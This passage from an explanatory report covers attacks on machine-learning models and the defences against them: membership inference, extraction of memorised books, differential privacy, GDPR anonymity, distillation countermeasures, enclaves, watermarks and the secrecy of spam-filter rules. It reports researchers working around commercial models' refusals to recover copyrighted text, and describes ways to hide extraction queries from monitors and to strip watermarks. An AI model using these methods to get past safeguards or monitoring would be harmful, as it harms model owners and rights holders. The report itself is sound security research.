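The researchers tried to check whether the extra knowledge explained the better results by giving it to an attack that used only losses. They measured success by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The attack with parameters scored 0.791, and the one with losses and the extra knowledge scored 0.737. But LiRA scored 0.767 without the extra knowledge, so the losses-only attack evidently didn't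 make good use of it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the parameters.

The exact version of the attack also needs a table with one row and one column for every weight, so the networks had at most 32 hidden neurons. A model with a billion weights would need a table with 10¹⁸ entries. Suri and colleagues tested an approximation that avoids the table and works almost as well, but it takes noticeable time for each record.

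Recent reviews still disagree about how much access to a model's parameters helps an attacker. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) cites the 2019 result and treats attacks without the parameters as nearly as effective as attacks with them. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* says that access to weights or internal calculations makes stronger inference possible. According to *G-Drift MIA* (2026), white-box attacks consistently did better on early deep networks, though they are often only modestly accurate. Suri and colleagues seem to be right about the theory, because the 2019 proof depends on an assumption that ordinary training doesn't meet. None of these studies has shown that a realistic attacker gains much from having the parameters.

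The weights do let a thief calculate the exact loss on as many records as he likes. Many commercial language models don't return the scores needed for this, as *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) notes, so an outsider has to estimate them. The attack in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) does this by having the model continue the same text many times and counting how often particular words, or words with similar meanings, come next. It worked on recent commercial models, but the repeated sampling takes much more computation than calculating the loss directly.

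### Membership in a language model's training data

Membership inference works poorly on language models even when the attacker can calculate the loss. Earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8, but many used text from before the model's training cutoff as members and later text as non-members. An attack could do well on that test by telling old text from new.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by choosing members and non-members at random from the same collection of web text. They trained over 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and attacked them with LiRA, using 128 reference models per attack. When the target was trained on each example once, as is common for large models, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model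 with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model.

The attack worked better when training data was repeated. Its AUC was 0.620 against a 44-million-parameter model trained with one pass over its data. Training the model with two passes over half as much data raised the AUC to 0.744. Few attackers could afford to train even one reference model the size of a commercial language model, so they would probably do worse than these figures. Some records may still be much easier to detect than average, since examples used late in training tended to be more vulnerable.

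### Text that comes back word for word

Language models can memorise some passages so thoroughly that they reproduce them. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They took passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

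p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of the correct next token, given everything before it. The product, p, is normally tiny. Even if the model gave each token a probability of 90%, p would be only 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%.

Most models had memorised little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised much of some popular ones. Passages with a p of at least 50% covered 43% of the first Harry Potter book, and passages with a p of at least 1% covered 91%. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, passages with a p of at least 1% covered 0.38%. The researchers got the model to generate the whole 304-page Harry Potter book almost exactly from only the first few words.

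The researchers also checked that the method could distinguish memorized text from good guesses. In a novel published after Llama was trained, the method found only standard copyright text and popular quotations. Llama assigned no other passage a probability above 10⁻¹³ per cent.

These tests required the weights or at least the probability of every token, but a customer can sometimes recover long texts through an ordinary interface. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial models to continue books. When simply asked, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 77% of the first Harry Potter book and Grok 3 returned 70%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned 96% and GPT-4.1 returned 4%, but only after the researchers worked around their refusals. Most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Someone who holds the weights can run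 the model without the company's output filters and can measure the probability of any passage directly, instead of waiting to see what the model writes.

A model can memorise a famous novel more easily than a private letter because the training data contains many copies of the novel or quotations from it. Most people's emails presumably appear once, if at all. But personal details can be short and easy to test. Sablayrolles and colleagues describe earlier work by Carlini and others, who compared the probabilities a model gave to different numbers after the words "My SSN is" (an SSN is an American social security number). If the model has memorised the real number, it will tend to give that number an unusually high probability.

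Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily membership inference identified an example and how easily they could extract it, so an owner can't substitute one test for the other.

### Protecting people without hiding the model

Differential privacy is a property of the training algorithm that limits how much any one record can influence the result. In Sablayrolles and colleagues' version, training is ε-differentially private if, for every record z, every set of other records and all parameters θ,

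ln( P(θ if z is in the data) / P(θ if z is not) ) < ε

The usual definition also applies the limit with the two probabilities swapped. A small ε means that training would have produced the same parameters with almost the same probability if the person had never contributed a record. An attacker who starts out 50% confident that the person's record was used can't raise that confidence by more than ε/4. With ε = 0.01, it can reach at most 50.25%.

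Differential privacy's guarantee applies to the weights themselves, so it holds even if the owner publishes them and the attacker knows every other training record. No calculation from the weights can get around it, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. By contrast, encrypting the weights doesn't stop the model's answers from revealing that someone was in the training data. Differential privacy doesn't prevent evasion, however. If an owner trained the spam filter with differential privacy and then published it, a spammer could still read the weight of "invoice".

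The standard method for training such a model, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, caps the effect of each record on each training step and then adds random noise. This usually makes the model less accurate. Their network for recognizing handwritten digits was 98.3% accurate when trained without the cap and noise. The table shows how accuracy changed as they strengthened the guarantee, and how sure an attacker who started at 50% could become at each value of ε. Their version of the guarantee also allows a very small probability of exceeding this limit, which the last column ignores.

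| ε | Accuracy | Attacker's maximum certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 97% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 95% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 62% |

At ε = 8, the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing, although real attacks usually fall far short of the maximum it allows. Accuracy fell more on a harder task, classifying small colour photographs, where it dropped from about 80% to 73% at the same ε. Language models lose performance too. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model trained with an ε of at most 2. Google found no detectable memorisation when it gave the model 50-token openings from the training data, but said the model performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

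The guarantee also covers only one unit of data at a time. For VaultGemma, a unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so someone whose details appear in many sequences gets weaker protection. And the guarantee doesn't hide facts about the group, because it limits only the effect of individual records. A company's filter could still reveal that its employees were writing about job cuts.

### When a model counts as anonymous

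The GDPR, the European data protection law, applies to personal data but not to anonymous data. In September 2024, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that such models can't always be considered anonymous and that regulators have to assess each case.

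Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood is "insignificant" that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data from its answers, intentionally or not. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* explains that the developer has to provide evidence that the model meets this standard, including evidence about attacks such as model inversion. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* adds that regulators should consider older European guidance on anonymisation, which covers whether someone could single out a person or link records about them.

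Secrecy can matter under these tests, because the available means depend on who has access to the model. A model might qualify as anonymous while its weights are on a guarded server and its answers reveal nothing personal, then stop qualifying if the weights leak. A model that qualifies because of differential privacy with a small ε would still qualify after a leak.

If a developer used personal data unlawfully but then made the model truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR wouldn't apply to running the model, provided running it involves no personal data. If personal data remain in the model, a company should make an appropriate check before deploying it that the developer didn't break the law.

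In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that whether data with the names removed are personal data for a particular holder depends on whether that holder can reasonably identify the people. By the same reasoning, a model's weights might be personal data for a company that can extract names from them, but not for one that can't. A German court has also ruled, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, that text memorised in a model's weights can be an infringing copy. The ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues described it in January 2026. It concerns copyright, but a regulator who accepted that weights can contain song lyrics would find it hard to deny that they can contain personal data such as an address.

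## Which defences keep a model hidden, and how well do they work?

A customer could recover all the weights of the four-word filter with five queries because the service returned precise probabilities. The owner's easiest remedy is to return less information.

### Rounding and withholding scores

Suppose the service rounds its probabilities before returning them. The customer sends the same five messages as before and runs the logistic formula backwards.

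| Word | True weight | Recovered from two decimal places | Recovered from one decimal place |
|---|---|---|---|
| "free" | 1.2 | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| "winner" | 1.6 | 1.61 | 1.25 |
| "invoice" | −0.9 | −0.91 | −1.35 |
| "meeting" | −1.1 | −1.10 | −1.35 |

Rounding the model's answers to two decimal places still lets the attacker make an excellent copy. Rounding to one decimal place keeps him from telling "invoice" from "meeting", though he could improve his estimates by trying combinations of words and noting where the rounded answer changes.

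Tramèr and colleagues tested how well rounding confidence scores protects models that choose among several labels. Rounding to four or five decimal places didn't hinder their equation-solving attack, and BigML already rounded to five. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that used only labels. Rounding hindered their attack on decision trees more, because it makes different leaves look alike. For most of the classification trees, rounding to three or four places severely reduced the attack's success, but for two of them, only rounding to two places reduced it.

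When the scores were withheld, copying linear models took about 50 times as many queries, but the label-only attacks still worked. Withholding scores also takes useful information away from honest customers, such as a mail administrator who needs to know which messages scored close to the threshold so they can be checked by hand. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) proposes judging each defence by a curve that plots what honest users lose against what the attacker still gains. It does not establish how good this trade-off can be in general.

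Changing how the owner trains the model doesn't solve the problem either. Differential privacy protects the training records, not the weights. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training algorithm that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. This algorithm is perfectly private, but a customer can still recover the weights. Tramèr and colleagues also suspected that ensembles, which combine the predictions of many models, would be harder to copy, but didn't test this. PDFrate was an ensemble of 1,000 trees, and attackers evaded it using a crude substitute model.

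### Answers that spoil the copy

An owner can also return scores that mislead anyone who trains on them. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz introduced this defence in *Prediction Poisoning* (2020). An attacker trains a copy by adjusting its weights to reduce the difference between its predictions and the service's scores. The owner chooses scores that make this adjustment point in the wrong direction.

Suppose the attacker's half-trained copy gives the prize email a 0.70 probability of being spam, and the true answer is 0.86. A training step changes the weight of each word in the message by

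step size × (service's answer − copy's prediction)

With a step size of 0.5, the true answer raises the copy's weights for "free" and "winner" by 0.08. If the service returns 0.55 instead, the step lowers them by 0.075. The message still counts as spam, so a customer who only needs the spam label is unaffected. But a customer who quarantines mail scoring above 0.8 would let the prize email through.

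With more than two labels, the owner has more directions to choose from. Orekondy and colleagues look for the altered probabilities ỹ that turn the copy's adjustment as far as possible from its proper direction, on condition that

Σ |ỹᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ ε

where y holds the true probabilities and ε limits how much the answer may change. The owner doesn't have the attacker's copy, so he calculates the directions on a stand-in network. In the best case the defence multiplied the copy's error rate by 85. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) presents a variant that pushes the copy in a direction of the owner's choosing, and that disturbs its training more than the original method did.

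If the owner alters the probabilities but leaves the top label unchanged, an attacker can get around the defence by training only on labels. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) describes a label-only attack on image classifiers and reports that it got past both prediction poisoning and adaptive misinformation, a defence that gives wrong answers to inputs unlike the ones the model was built for. To stop such attackers, an owner has to falsify labels, which gives honest users wrong answers too. On a standard set of small photographs, the owner's model was 91.56% accurate without a defence, 85.14% with the strongest setting of adaptive misinformation, and 89.45% with a strong setting of prediction poisoning.

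The owner of a language model can limit the damage by altering answers only for customers he suspects. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American companies change responses "subtly" for suspected distillers. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures. An alteration therefore has to be small enough to pass their checks but large enough to harm a student model. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it, which seems harder to justify than refusing him openly.

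### Limits, identity checks and patterns

All of these attacks need queries, so an owner can limit how many each customer sends. The simpler of Lowd and Meek's word-finding attacks took 3,083 test messages against naive Bayes. If each account were limited to 100 messages a day, a spammer would need a month with one account but could finish in a day with 31.

The campaigns against language models have spread their requests much more thinly than that. At the peak of the July 2026 campaign against OpenAI, each user sent about four extraction requests on average, too few for any reasonable limit to catch. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI later linked similar prompts to more than 15,000 users. Tom's Hardware describes a different case, in which Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests from its own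 customers to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days, or fewer than six per account per day.

Identity checks make additional accounts harder to get. Anthropic tightened them for education, research and start-up accounts, according to AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation*. The security agencies also advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and to compare records with cloud platforms and resellers, since a distiller may use several of these services at once. These checks delay honest customers and reduce their privacy.

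Another approach is to make queries take more computing time. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues, 2022) proposes making each customer's computer solve a puzzle before it can read an answer. The puzzle gets harder as the customer's queries reveal more about the model. This increased the work for an attacker by a factor of up to 100 and at most doubled it for ordinary users. But the system has to know which queries come from the same person, so using many new accounts weakens this defence too.

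An owner can also look at what the queries contain. *PRADA* (2018) describes a detector that compares each new query with the same customer's earlier queries that received the same label, and measures the distance to the nearest one. For honest customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Attackers at the time mostly built their queries by altering earlier ones in regular steps, which produces a different distribution. The detector raises an alarm when a statistical test finds this difference. A spammer testing one word at a time would stand out, because nearly all his messages differ by a single word from one he has already sent. The detector caught every extraction attack known at the time, without false alarms.

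It relied on attackers using artificial queries, but they can use ordinary ones. For example, a competitor who copies a spam filter by sending it 100,000 ordinary emails can look like a customer who receives a lot of email. In *Knockoff Nets* (2018), Orekondy and colleagues copied image classifiers by sending them ordinary photographs. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), Atli, Szyller and colleagues built a detector to flag photographs unlike those the model was meant for, but found that an attacker with more suitable photographs could evade it. *MISLEADER* (2025) notes that most defences still assume an attacker's queries look unusual, and proposes one that doesn't.

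### What monitoring can't guarantee

Better detectors might solve this problem in practice, but there is a mathematical reason to doubt that any detector can offer a general guarantee. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2022) considers every defence that decides whom to block by examining queries. He requires the defence to be complete, meaning that honest customers can use the model freely, and sound, meaning that it catches attackers before they can reverse-engineer the model.

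Karchmer proves that no efficient defence of this kind has both properties for models that a reasonably small decision tree can express. The proof relies on a standard assumption in cryptography, that learning parity with noise is hard. In this problem, someone chooses a secret set of positions in a string of bits, then reports for each of many random strings whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even, with occasional errors. The assumption is that nobody without the secret can efficiently tell these reports from coin tosses.

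An attacker can use cryptography to disguise his queries. He generates them with a secret key, so they look random to anyone without it. The key also lets him combine the answers to learn the model. A monitor that could tell his queries from random ones could also break the cryptographic assumption behind the method. If that assumption holds, a monitor that lets random queries from honest users through must let his through too.

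Karchmer's theorem may not apply to a spam filter, because it assumes that honest queries follow simple distributions, in which each feature varies independently of the others. In real emails, words such as "invoice" and "attached" tend to appear together, and a monitor could use such patterns to detect an attack. An attacker who has to send plausible emails may also find it hard to send the exact combinations of features the method requires. Still, an owner can't assume that there is always some analysis of the queries that would reveal an attack.

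### How the providers protect hidden reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic combine several of these defences. Broadly, both limit where their encrypted reasoning traces can be reused, screen requests for extraction attempts, and ban networks of accounts. In November 2026 OpenAI published results from an internal test of its new safeguards. Six attacker models automatically adapted their attempts to the system's responses, according to OKdiario. The table shows how often they recovered hidden reasoning on average, with the second row taken from Asianet Newsable.

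| Reasoning that the attack targeted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

This is a large improvement, and testing with adaptive attackers is the right method. But OpenAI designed both the safeguards and the test. It also changed the model at the same time as the safeguards, so the figures don't separate the effects of the two changes. Human attackers may also find methods that the six models didn't.

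A success rate of 0.2% may be low enough to hinder distillation. At that rate, the distillers would have got 32 traces instead of 8,640 from the 16,000 requests at the peak of the July campaign. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs distillers can obtain. They could compensate by sending more requests, but they would then need more accounts, and the company would have more chances to notice them.

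Anthropic estimates from real traffic, not a test, that distillers now get 90 to 99% less data. The estimate is based on the number of reasoning tokens they extract, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic calls the evidence early, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* (2026) notes that nobody has independently audited the figures. The figures also can't include extraction that Anthropic failed to recognise, so a campaign that learnt to avoid its detectors would look like a drop in extraction.

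Distillers can also switch providers. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reports a claim by anonymous sources that Anthropic's restrictions pushed the two companies towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser. No public technical evidence confirms this. If it is true, Anthropic's figures include some distillation that moved elsewhere as well as some that it prevented.

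The defence can also inconvenience honest developers. Programs that rewrite earlier parts of a conversation, for instance to summarise a long one, may now get an error, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* (2026). A developer can have the service drop the affected reasoning, but the model may then produce many more tokens. On several models the rule covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw most abuse among new accounts, but on two of the newest models it covers all accounts.

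Anthropic claims that its detectors wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of cases. If that rate is per request, a developer who sends a million legitimate requests a month might have up to 1,000 refused. Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some refused requests, to make repeated attempts expensive. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* (2026) notes that the charge also applies to legitimate users, and that Anthropic doesn't know how long its defences will hold against new methods.

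### Making stolen knowledge go out of date

A spam filter's owner can let spammers learn its rule and then change the rule by retraining the filter. Lowd and Meek's filters recovered completely once retrained, but spammers can then search for new words. A spammer who can send 10,000 test messages a day would need about seven hours to build a new list against naive Bayes. The spammer could then use that list for most of a week if the owner retrains weekly. Daily retraining would cut this to about 17 hours and force the spammer to repeat the search every day.

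Frequent retraining has its own risk, because spammers write some of the mail the filter learns from. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues sent the SpamBayes filter spam full of ordinary words. After retraining, the filter treated those words as suspicious and blocked legitimate mail that contained them. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. Checking new training data for such attacks slows retraining.

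Instead of replacing the filter, the owner could train several and choose one at random for each message. A spammer who tests words then gets inconsistent answers, and what he learns about one filter may not apply to the next. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) found that an attacker can still reverse-engineer a randomised filter, though only imperfectly, and that whether randomising is worthwhile depends on whom the attacker targets.

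Choosing among the filters with equal probability was usually the best policy against an attacker with one particular target, even if some filters were less accurate. It was usually best not to randomise at all if the attacker was indiscriminate. For example, if a spammer can beat one of two filters and the owner uses each half the time, 5 million of the spammer's 10 million messages still arrive, and everybody's mail goes through the less accurate filter half the time. A 50% chance of failure matters much more to someone who sends a single fraudulent email to a company's accountant.

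### Sealed hardware

Chrome and Cylance had to put their models on other people's computers, where hashing and encryption didn't protect them for long. The most reliable fix is to move the model to the model owner's server, but then Chrome would have to send Google every page it checked. An enclave, a sealed area of a processor, is meant to avoid this choice. The processor encrypts the memory of the program running in the enclave so that even the computer's owner can't read it. It also signs a certificate identifying the running program, and the model's owner releases the model's decryption key only after checking the certificate.

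Hanzlik and colleagues built MLCapsule on such an enclave, using Intel's SGX technology. They also proposed running defences against model stealing inside the enclave, since the provider can't watch queries that never leave the customer's machine. Intel has since dropped SGX from its consumer processors, so a company couldn't rely on it today to protect a filter on ordinary laptops.

Enclaves are now used mainly in data centres, where they let a company run its model on a cloud provider's machines without trusting the provider's staff. Large models also need this protection on graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia has offered it since the H100. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, found that the protection slowed typical language model requests by less than 10%, and the largest models hardly at all. Most of the delay came from moving encrypted data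 between the main processor and the GPU.

In 2025 several research groups showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat these protections cheaply. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Intel and AMD enclaves that uses a roughly $50 device placed between the processor and its memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) extended this type of attack to newer memory for under $1,000. The researchers obtained the keys that processors use to sign their certificates, which let them also undermine the protection of Nvidia's GPUs.

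Hanzlik and colleagues' proof assumes that nobody can forge such a certificate. Someone who can may convince the model's owner that an ordinary program is a sealed one, and receive the key. Intel and AMD replied that their products don't claim to resist physical attacks. That position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, where an attacker would need to reach the machine, but it doesn't help an owner who ships a model to customers, because each customer has physical access to their own computer.

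### Computing on encrypted data

When a model runs on its owner's server, a customer may not want the owner to read the emails he sends to it. Encrypted inference hides the emails from the owner and the model's weights from the customer. The customer encrypts the ones and zeros that describe an email, using a type of encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted data. The owner multiplies the encrypted values by his weights and adds up the results without decrypting anything, and only the customer can read the total.

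For the prize email, the customer decrypts a total of 2.8 without seeing the weights, and the owner never sees the email. But the customer could get the four weights directly by sending four one-word messages, without breaking the encryption. Even if a more elaborate protocol reveals only the verdict, he can still use the label-only attacks. This defence also interferes with monitoring, because the owner can't read the queries to check them for suspicious patterns.

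Encrypted computation is fast for a weighted sum but slow for a large model. In 2023, Dong, Lu and colleagues reported that PUMA, a system that splits encrypted data among three servers, took around five minutes to generate each token with LLaMA 7B. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours. Later systems are faster, but still far slower than running a large model without encryption.

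Like encrypted inference, enclaves don't stop users from learning about a model from its answers. Sealing or encrypting the computation is worthwhile when the owner would otherwise have to hand over the model file, but the owner still needs to control the answers.

### Recognising a copy afterwards

An owner who can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. A watermark is behaviour that the owner builds into the model for this purpose. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) train a model to give prearranged wrong answers to a secret set of inputs.

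The spam filter's owner could write ten strange messages that any sensible filter would probably block, and train his own filter to let them through. If an unrelated filter has an independent 10% chance of passing each message, its chance of passing all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. A competitor's filter that passes all ten is therefore almost certainly a copy. Another reason to keep the messages secret is that a spammer who learned what they have in common could use it to evade the filter.

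This kind of watermark works best when somebody has taken the model file. A distiller who sends the model ordinary emails may never submit anything like the ten messages, in which case his copy won't learn how to treat them. *How to Steer Your Adversary* notes that owners therefore need different watermarks for models copied through queries. Somebody who has the file can also try to remove the watermark, for example by training the model further. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues tested many schemes for image classifiers in *SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* (2022) and concluded that none was robust in practice.

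The owner of a language model can watermark its text so that a student model trained on that text inherits the watermark. The owner makes the model slightly favour certain words in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a statistical test can detect it. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) detected traces of the pattern in a student model with high confidence, even when only 5% of its training text was watermarked. But whoever trains the student can remove the watermark. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) eliminated the inherited pattern with two methods, paraphrasing the training text and correcting the student's word choices as it wrote. The second method preserved what the student had learnt.

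A fingerprint uses peculiarities that the model already has, so the owner doesn't need to change it. If a competitor's spam filter repeated dozens of the original's mistakes, it would look suspicious. In dataset inference, a related method, the owner checks whether the suspected copy is unusually confident about the owner's training examples. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* that this method can wrongly identify an independent model as a copy, because a model trained on similar data may behave the same way. Companies that filter the same kinds of spam would often have similar training data.

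The owner could also keep records of how he trained the model. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposes saving the weights at intervals during training, so that a verifier can repeat some of the steps and check that they lead from one saved set to the next. A thief who has only the finished weights would lack these records. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Zhang, Liu and colleagues found ways to forge them with less computation than training takes. Even unforgeable records wouldn't expose a distiller, because he trained his own model and can produce genuine records of doing so.

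## Should detection rules be secret at all?

Cryptographers have long argued that a system's security shouldn't depend on hiding how it works. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers, including that the enemy could capture the system without causing its users trouble and that users could change the key whenever they liked. The rule now called Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

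AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's web traffic, follows this principle. Its design is public, but an attacker still faces at least 2¹²⁸ possible keys. If a key leaks, its owner can generate another, and the cipher is as strong as before.

### Designing a filter as if spammers had read it

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the owner of the four-word filter would assume that spammers know the words, the weights and the threshold. This is a sensible precaution because such secrets leak. Google hashed the features of Chrome's phishing filter, but researchers recovered most of them.

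Secrecy can also hide a filter's weaknesses. Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter mostly resisted spammers better than naive Bayes when they guessed which words to add, but it was easier to evade for a spammer who knew the weights. An owner who tested only against guessing might therefore have picked the filter that was more vulnerable to an informed spammer.

*Wild Patterns* recommends testing classifiers against an attacker with perfect knowledge, because this estimates the worst damage an attack could do. It also suggests plotting each classifier's accuracy against the strength of the attack, since the classifier that does best without an attack may do worse than others under a strong one. Barreno and colleagues would also rather overestimate an attacker than underestimate him.

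An owner can run all these tests without publishing anything. The case for publishing also requires that outsiders will find flaws and help fix them, and that their help will be worth more than what spammers learn. Publishing works for ciphers, which many experts try to break to build their reputations.

### SpamAssassin's open rules

SpamAssassin, a free spam filter that dates from 2001, publishes its rules. Each rule tests for one property of a message, such as a phrase in the body or a malformed header, and carries a score. The filter adds up the scores of the rules a message matches and, by default, marks the message as spam at 5 points. A spammer can read every rule, or install the program and score drafts in private. Honest senders also check their scores, and Postmark, an email delivery company, has a free web page that returns SpamAssassin's score for any message.

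Spammers have exploited the published rules. Early versions gave a large negative score, indicating legitimate mail, to messages whose headers contained a particular haiku. A company called Habeas held the copyright and licensed the poem only to senders who promised not to send spam, so it could sue anyone else who used it. By early 2004 spammers were pasting the haiku into their messages anyway to get past the filter.

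SpamAssassin has nevertheless stayed in use for more than twenty years, probably in part because it doesn't rely only on its published rules. It can consult blocklists of addresses and websites that spammers are currently using. A spammer can't get off a blocklist by rewording his message, even though he can look himself up on it. SpamAssassin also includes a statistical filter that each site can train on its own mail.

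Gordon Cormack and Thomas Lynam tested several spam filters on about 49,000 messages that one person received in 2003 and 2004. SpamAssassin missed several times as much spam with its fixed rules alone as when it also learnt from corrections to its classifications of that person's mail. This doesn't prove that publication weakened the fixed rules, because training on someone's own mail would probably help in any case. A fair test would need two identical filters, one published and one secret, used against the same spammers. But SpamAssassin shows that a filter with an open design can remain useful if some of what it relies on differs between sites and keeps changing.

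### A filter has no key

A cipher's key is a random string, and its owner can replace it without changing anything else. A filter's weights are the closest thing it has to a key, but they have to fit the mail. If the four weights leaked and the owner retrained on similar messages, "invoice" would still count as evidence that an email is legitimate, because honest people would still be sending invoices.

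A correct key is good evidence that its user is authorised. The word "invoice" is weaker evidence that an email is legitimate, because it is only more common in legitimate mail than in spam, and anyone can type it. Spammers can also put their message where the filter doesn't look. *Wild Patterns* describes how they began to put their text inside images in 2005. Developers responded with software that could read the text and with signatures of known spam images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, which made them look like the puzzles that websites use to keep out spammers' programs.

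Secrecy that lasts only a few hours can therefore be worth having, because a filter's rules may change every day. If the owner retrains daily, a spammer who spends seven hours finding new good words loses 29% of the day. Publishing each day's weights would let the spammer start evading the filter immediately.

### When disclosure helps the defender

In a 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the American law professor Peter Swire tried to reconcile the computer experts' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". He distinguishes four cases by how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

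| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

A filter's weights belong in the bottom row because publishing them lets a spammer get through with fewer added words and no test messages. Swire thinks disclosure helps defenders more when there are many independent users and no way to inform only the friendly ones. This describes SpamAssassin, whose users run their own copies and can improve the rules. Disclosure helps defenders less when a central authority can improve the defences by itself, as Google can for Gmail.

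Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), compares a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but others soon learn to walk around it. Spam filters face thousands of low-effort attacks from people who can share what they find, so by this reasoning their secrets shouldn't last. The defender can surprise trespassers again by filling in old pits and digging new ones at unpredictable times. Retraining a filter has a similar effect if the new weights differ enough from the old ones.

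Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which an attacker may never notice even after repeated attacks. In a comment on a blog post by Shostack (2004), Swire accepted that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack, and called surveillance the one clear case for secrecy. A filter that blocks messages immediately is more like the pit, because a spammer with a test account can see which messages were blocked. If the owner instead let the test messages through, recorded who sent them and closed the accounts a month later, the spammer would have trouble working out what had led to the closures.

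Researchers have measured the effects of disclosure for software flaws, but not for filters. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws that became fully public with flaws whose details went to a limited group. Attacks on the fully public flaws spread faster and reached more targets. According to a London School of Economics blog post, the total number of attacks was about the same in both cases, because attacks on the public flaws also ended sooner. The researchers infer that publicity made defenders act faster.

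The same might be true of a filter with a programming error, such as PDFrate, which reads parts of a file that PDF readers ignore. It is less likely to be true of the weight given to the word "invoice", which isn't an error a programmer can correct.

Owners may also exaggerate their need for secrecy. Swire argues that government agencies and companies with monopoly power tend to hide more than is good for society, so their judgement that a rule must stay secret is weak evidence that it must.

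### Applicants who change their features

A spam filter's owner wants every spammer to fail, but a bank or a school that classifies applicants would be glad to accept many of them. Applicants may change their features to get a better decision, a problem researchers call strategic classification.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. The number of books in a child's home is a good predictor of success at school, but if schools used it to select pupils, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

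They describe the problem as a game between a Jury and a Contestant:

1. The Jury publishes a classifier.
2. The Contestant, who has features x, may change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he will pay anything less than 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance.
3. The Jury classifies x′, and wins if the decision is the one that the original x deserved.

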